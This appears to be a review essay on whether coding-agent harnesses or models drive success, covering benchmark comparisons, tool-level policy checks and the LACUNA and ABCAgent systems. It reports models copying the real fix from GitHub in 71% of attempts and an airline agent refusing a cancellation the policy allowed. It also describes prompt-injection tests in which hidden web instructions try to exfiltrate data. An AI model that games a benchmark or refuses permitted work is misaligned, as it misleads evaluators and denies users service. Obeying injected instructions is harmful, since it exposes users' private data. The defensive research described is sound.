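Repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Changing the harness also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. Averaged over the models, no harness was measurably better than another. Even Anthropic's model did no better in Anthropic's own harness on these tasks. On a larger set of easier tasks, it did about two points better in that harness, which could be chance.

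The best harness for one model can be the worst for another. With Qwen3.8-27B on the easier tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses. One likely reason is that it doesn't prompt the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent.

Other recent studies found mostly similar results. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, used 80 private or newly published tasks, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in a neutral one, and GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's and 54.4% in the neutral one. In Anthropic's harness, Claude scored 9 points lower than in the neutral one on repairs to real projects but almost 24 points higher on programming contests. Arjmandi split the tasks this way only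 after seeing the data, and there were just 19 contest tasks, so the pattern needs a new test. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents 58 series of requests in which each request starts from the code left by the one before. None of the four models tested had a higher success rate in any of three fuller harnesses than in mini-SWE-agent.

The model's apparent contribution to an agent's success depends on which models one compares. In Liu and Han's table, Claude Code solves more than three times as many tasks with the strongest model as with the weakest. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared two models of similar strength in three harnesses. Changing the model moved the success rate by 4 to 10 points and changing the harness moved it by 0 to 8, but with only 50 tasks, most of these differences could be noise.

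### When a harness makes a large difference

Some published gaps are much bigger. Liu and Han cite a study in which scores differed by 27.4 points across five harnesses running the same model. But one of those harnesses scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so the gap partly reflects the quality of that connection. Liu and Han also cite models that lost up to 29 points outside the harness whose transcripts they had been trained on.

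*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) provides a more convincing case. Lewis limited a model to a window of 20,480 tokens, the most text it could take in at once, and compared two versions of one harness. One kept the whole conversation, while the other shortened old tool results as the window filled up and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The second version raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169, and it also helped three other models. A window that small is unusual now. Claude Code's standing instructions and tool descriptions alone take up 16,600 tokens, which would fill most of it.

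Harnesses often differ more in cost than in success. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable improvement in success for the higher price. The smallest harness isn't always the cheapest, because the model may need more steps in it. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and used the most tokens. Vats and Golev report a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task between two harnesses, but this is probably too high, because the lower figure works out to about 750 tokens per turn, too few for a harness that resends the conversation each turn.

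### What this means for Marcus's claim

In these comparisons, a 100-line loop gets about the same results as Claude Code from the same model, which contradicts the idea that an elaborate harness is what makes Claude Code good. Liu and Han also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, which found no significant gain with a fixed model, although token use nearly doubled.

They don't show that symbolic methods contribute little, because every harness in them includes a loop and nearly all let the model run code. Liu and Han did try taking tools away from Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. Removing the command line, which an agent normally needs to run tests, changed the result on the 45 hard tasks by at most one. So did removing the file-editing tools, or going back to a release from a year earlier. That is a striking result for a strong model, but SWE-bench consists of old public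 bugs, and the model may remember some of the fixes. (When Liu and Han first allowed web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts.)

Marcus could also reply that better models are partly a product of symbolic methods, since developers train them with rewards from tests and proof checkers. That is true, but print.ts is not evidence of how models are trained.

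The harness may matter less as models improve. Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of the hard tasks in all three harnesses, while some weaker models' scores varied much more. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the stronger models in the table, had the largest gap between harnesses on those tasks, and only one frontier model was tested in all three. On the easier tasks, Opus 5.5 solved over 93% in every harness, which leaves little room for a better harness to raise its score.

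### Checking actions against a policy

Developers may add rules to limit what an agent does, as well as to help it solve more tasks. An agent that can issue refunds or delete files may need such limits even if it seldom makes mistakes.

Winikoff, in *LLM-Symbolic Systems*, looked at how Qwen3-Max handled simulated airline customers in τ²-bench, a set of customer-service conversations. The agent had a written policy to follow. Its rule for cancellations amounts to this:

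```
a booking can be cancelled if
    none of its flights has been used, and
    (it was made less than 24 hours ago, or the airline cancelled the flight,
     or it is in business class, or insurance covers the reason)
```

The agent failed 7 of the 50 conversations Winikoff examined, and in three of these it misapplied the policy. In one, the agent compared only the dates and cancelled a booking made more than 24 hours earlier. Winikoff suggests building policy checks into the tools, so that the cancellation tool won't cancel a booking that doesn't qualify.

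That would have stopped this mistake and another in which the agent changed a ticket it wasn't allowed to change. It wouldn't have fixed the third, where the agent refused a cancellation that the policy permits, because a check on actions can't make the model attempt an action. Winikoff didn't build the combined system, so nobody knows how many more conversations it would have handled correctly.

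### LACUNA: type-checking each action

In *LACUNA*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a compiler to check every action. Their agent acts by writing short pieces of Scala code. The surrounding program makes a call such as `agent[Int]("subtract 50 and return the new balance")`, where `Int` means the result must be a whole number. The LLM writes code for this request, and the compiler checks it as if a programmer had typed it at that point. If the code passes, it runs. If not, the LLM receives the error messages and tries again.

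Suppose the balance is 100, and the LLM's code subtracts 50 and then returns the text "remaining: 50". The code is required to return a whole number, so the compiler rejects it before any of it runs, and the balance stays at 100. In an ordinary Python agent, the subtraction would already have happened when the error appeared, and a retry might subtract another 50.

The compiler can also limit which resources the code may use. Code can read a file only if the surrounding program has given it a value that permits this, and it can't keep that value for later. If a web page contains a hidden instruction to send private data to an attacker, the model may follow it, but the code it writes to send the data won't compile unless the program has given that code network access.

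When the researchers tested this protection with planted instructions of that kind, the attacker succeeded in 7 of 949 attempts with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 of 949 with o4-mini. Two earlier defences, CaMeL and TACIT, allowed no more than one success with either model. LACUNA does not block an attack that misuses access the task needs.

The protection came with a lower success rate. On 392 conversations from τ²-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% as an ordinary tool-calling agent. That is a difference of about 55 conversations, though Zhao and colleagues describe the result as "on par". Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% without it. The compiler rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek's code in the retail conversations, and up to 89% of Gemini's in telecom. Some of the loss probably comes from having to write Scala, which is rarer than Python in training data,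 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of type-checking. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of DeepSeek's code and the agent answered 27.1% correctly, but there was no ordinary agent to compare it with.

Code that passes can still do the wrong thing. If the LLM subtracts 500 instead of 50, the result is still a whole number.

### Agent Behavior as Code

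LACUNA's model writes new code for each action. ABCAgent, the system in *Agent Behavior as Code* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), instead has an LLM write one program for a whole family of tasks. The program controls the steps and calls an LLM only where it needs one. Details that vary, such as a customer's name or a search term, are parameters. For a similar task, ABCAgent runs the same program with new values. If that fails, the LLM revises the program, which must still solve the earlier tasks.

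A program written from one example may work only for that example. So the LLM also invents variants of the task, and the system rejects any program whose behaviour doesn't change as it should. In a test without this check, the programs filled in no records correctly on a set of repetitive web tasks, and one ignored its input.

The baseline was Claude Code with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows success rates in per cent and ABCAgent's cost as a multiple of the baseline's.

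| Tasks | Claude Code | ABCAgent | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General research questions (GAIA) | 76.4 | 72.7 | 1.1 |
| Variants of those questions | 59.5 | 57.1 | 0.8 |
| One-off tasks in office software (WorkArena) | 84.9 | 62.4 | 2.4 |
| Office tasks with loops and branches | 58.3 | 64.3 | 1.0 |
| School arithmetic from templates (GSM-Symbolic) | 97.3 | 98.3 | 0.14 |
| Telecom customers, all four attempts right | 47.4 | 71.9 | 0.08 |
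| Airline customers, all four attempts right | 58.0 | 60.0 | 0.18 |

Only the gains in arithmetic and telecom are clearly larger than chance would explain. GSM-Symbolic is nearly ideal for this method because its problems are all variations on 100 templates, and ABCAgent solved 92.6% of the instances without writing a new program. In telecom, part of ABCAgent's advantage came from having seen transcripts of earlier conversations. When Claude Code had them too, its single-attempt success rate rose from 60.3% to 67.1%, compared with 78.9% for ABCAgent. The program still seems to help, but less than the table suggests.

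On one-off office tasks, the system did extra work to write programs it never reused, and it also performed worse. Its programs often ended on the wrong page, for example by filling in an order without reaching the confirmation page. A stored program can also repeat a wrong action across many inputs with no model checking the results, so Qi and colleagues recommend that a person review programs whose actions have serious consequences.

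### Older agent research and the cost of rules

Researchers were designing software agents decades before LLMs, and some of them think today's developers are neglecting useful work on planning, belief revision and coordination between agents. Winikoff cites a review that found most of these ideas missing from LLM agents or present only in a shallow form. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) argue that LLM agents lack a layer that would monitor the whole run and intervene when it goes wrong. They propose ways to measure such monitoring but report no experiments. The older architecture Soar did something similar, creating a subgoal to get unstuck when it got stuck, but they acknowledge that monitoring remains an open problem in the older agent research too.

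The leaked source code has a good example of why monitoring matters. When a conversation gets too long, Claude Code asks the model to summarise it, and this can fail. According to a comment in the code, 1,279 sessions had at least 50 failures in a row, wasting about 250,000 model calls a day. The fix was to stop trying after three failures. Tech Trenches accuses Anthropic of releasing the software with the bug, but bits-bytes-nn found this limit in the leaked code, so Anthropic had apparently fixed it. A counter can handle this kind of fault without a theory of cognition, but it is harder to write a rule that detects when an agent has spent an hour fixing the wrong function.

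Rules also have to be correct, and the airline policy is easy to encode wrongly. In the case where the agent wrongly refused a cancellation, the passenger had missed the flight, so the departure date had passed but the ticket was unused. A programmer who coded "used" as "the departure date has passed" would build the same error into the tool, which would then refuse every such cancellation. In another conversation, the agent refused compensation, as the policy seems to require, but the benchmark marked this as a failure. The airline has to decide what such a policy means before anyone can formalise it.

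Someone then has to keep the rules up to date. If the airline extends its cancellation period to 48 hours, a developer must change both the text the model reads and the check in the tool. If the developer changes only the text, the agent will promise cancellations that the tool refuses. Harnesses also change quickly, and Barbaste and colleagues had to substantially revise three of their findings after one quarter. Procedures built around an old model's weaknesses can also hold back a newer one, as happened when the AI Cyber Challenge systems ran on 2026 models.

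Winikoff therefore advises developers to consider whether they have the expertise, time and money to build the symbolic part. If a task doesn't need conversation at run time, he suggests having the LLM write an ordinary program that people can inspect and test before they use it.
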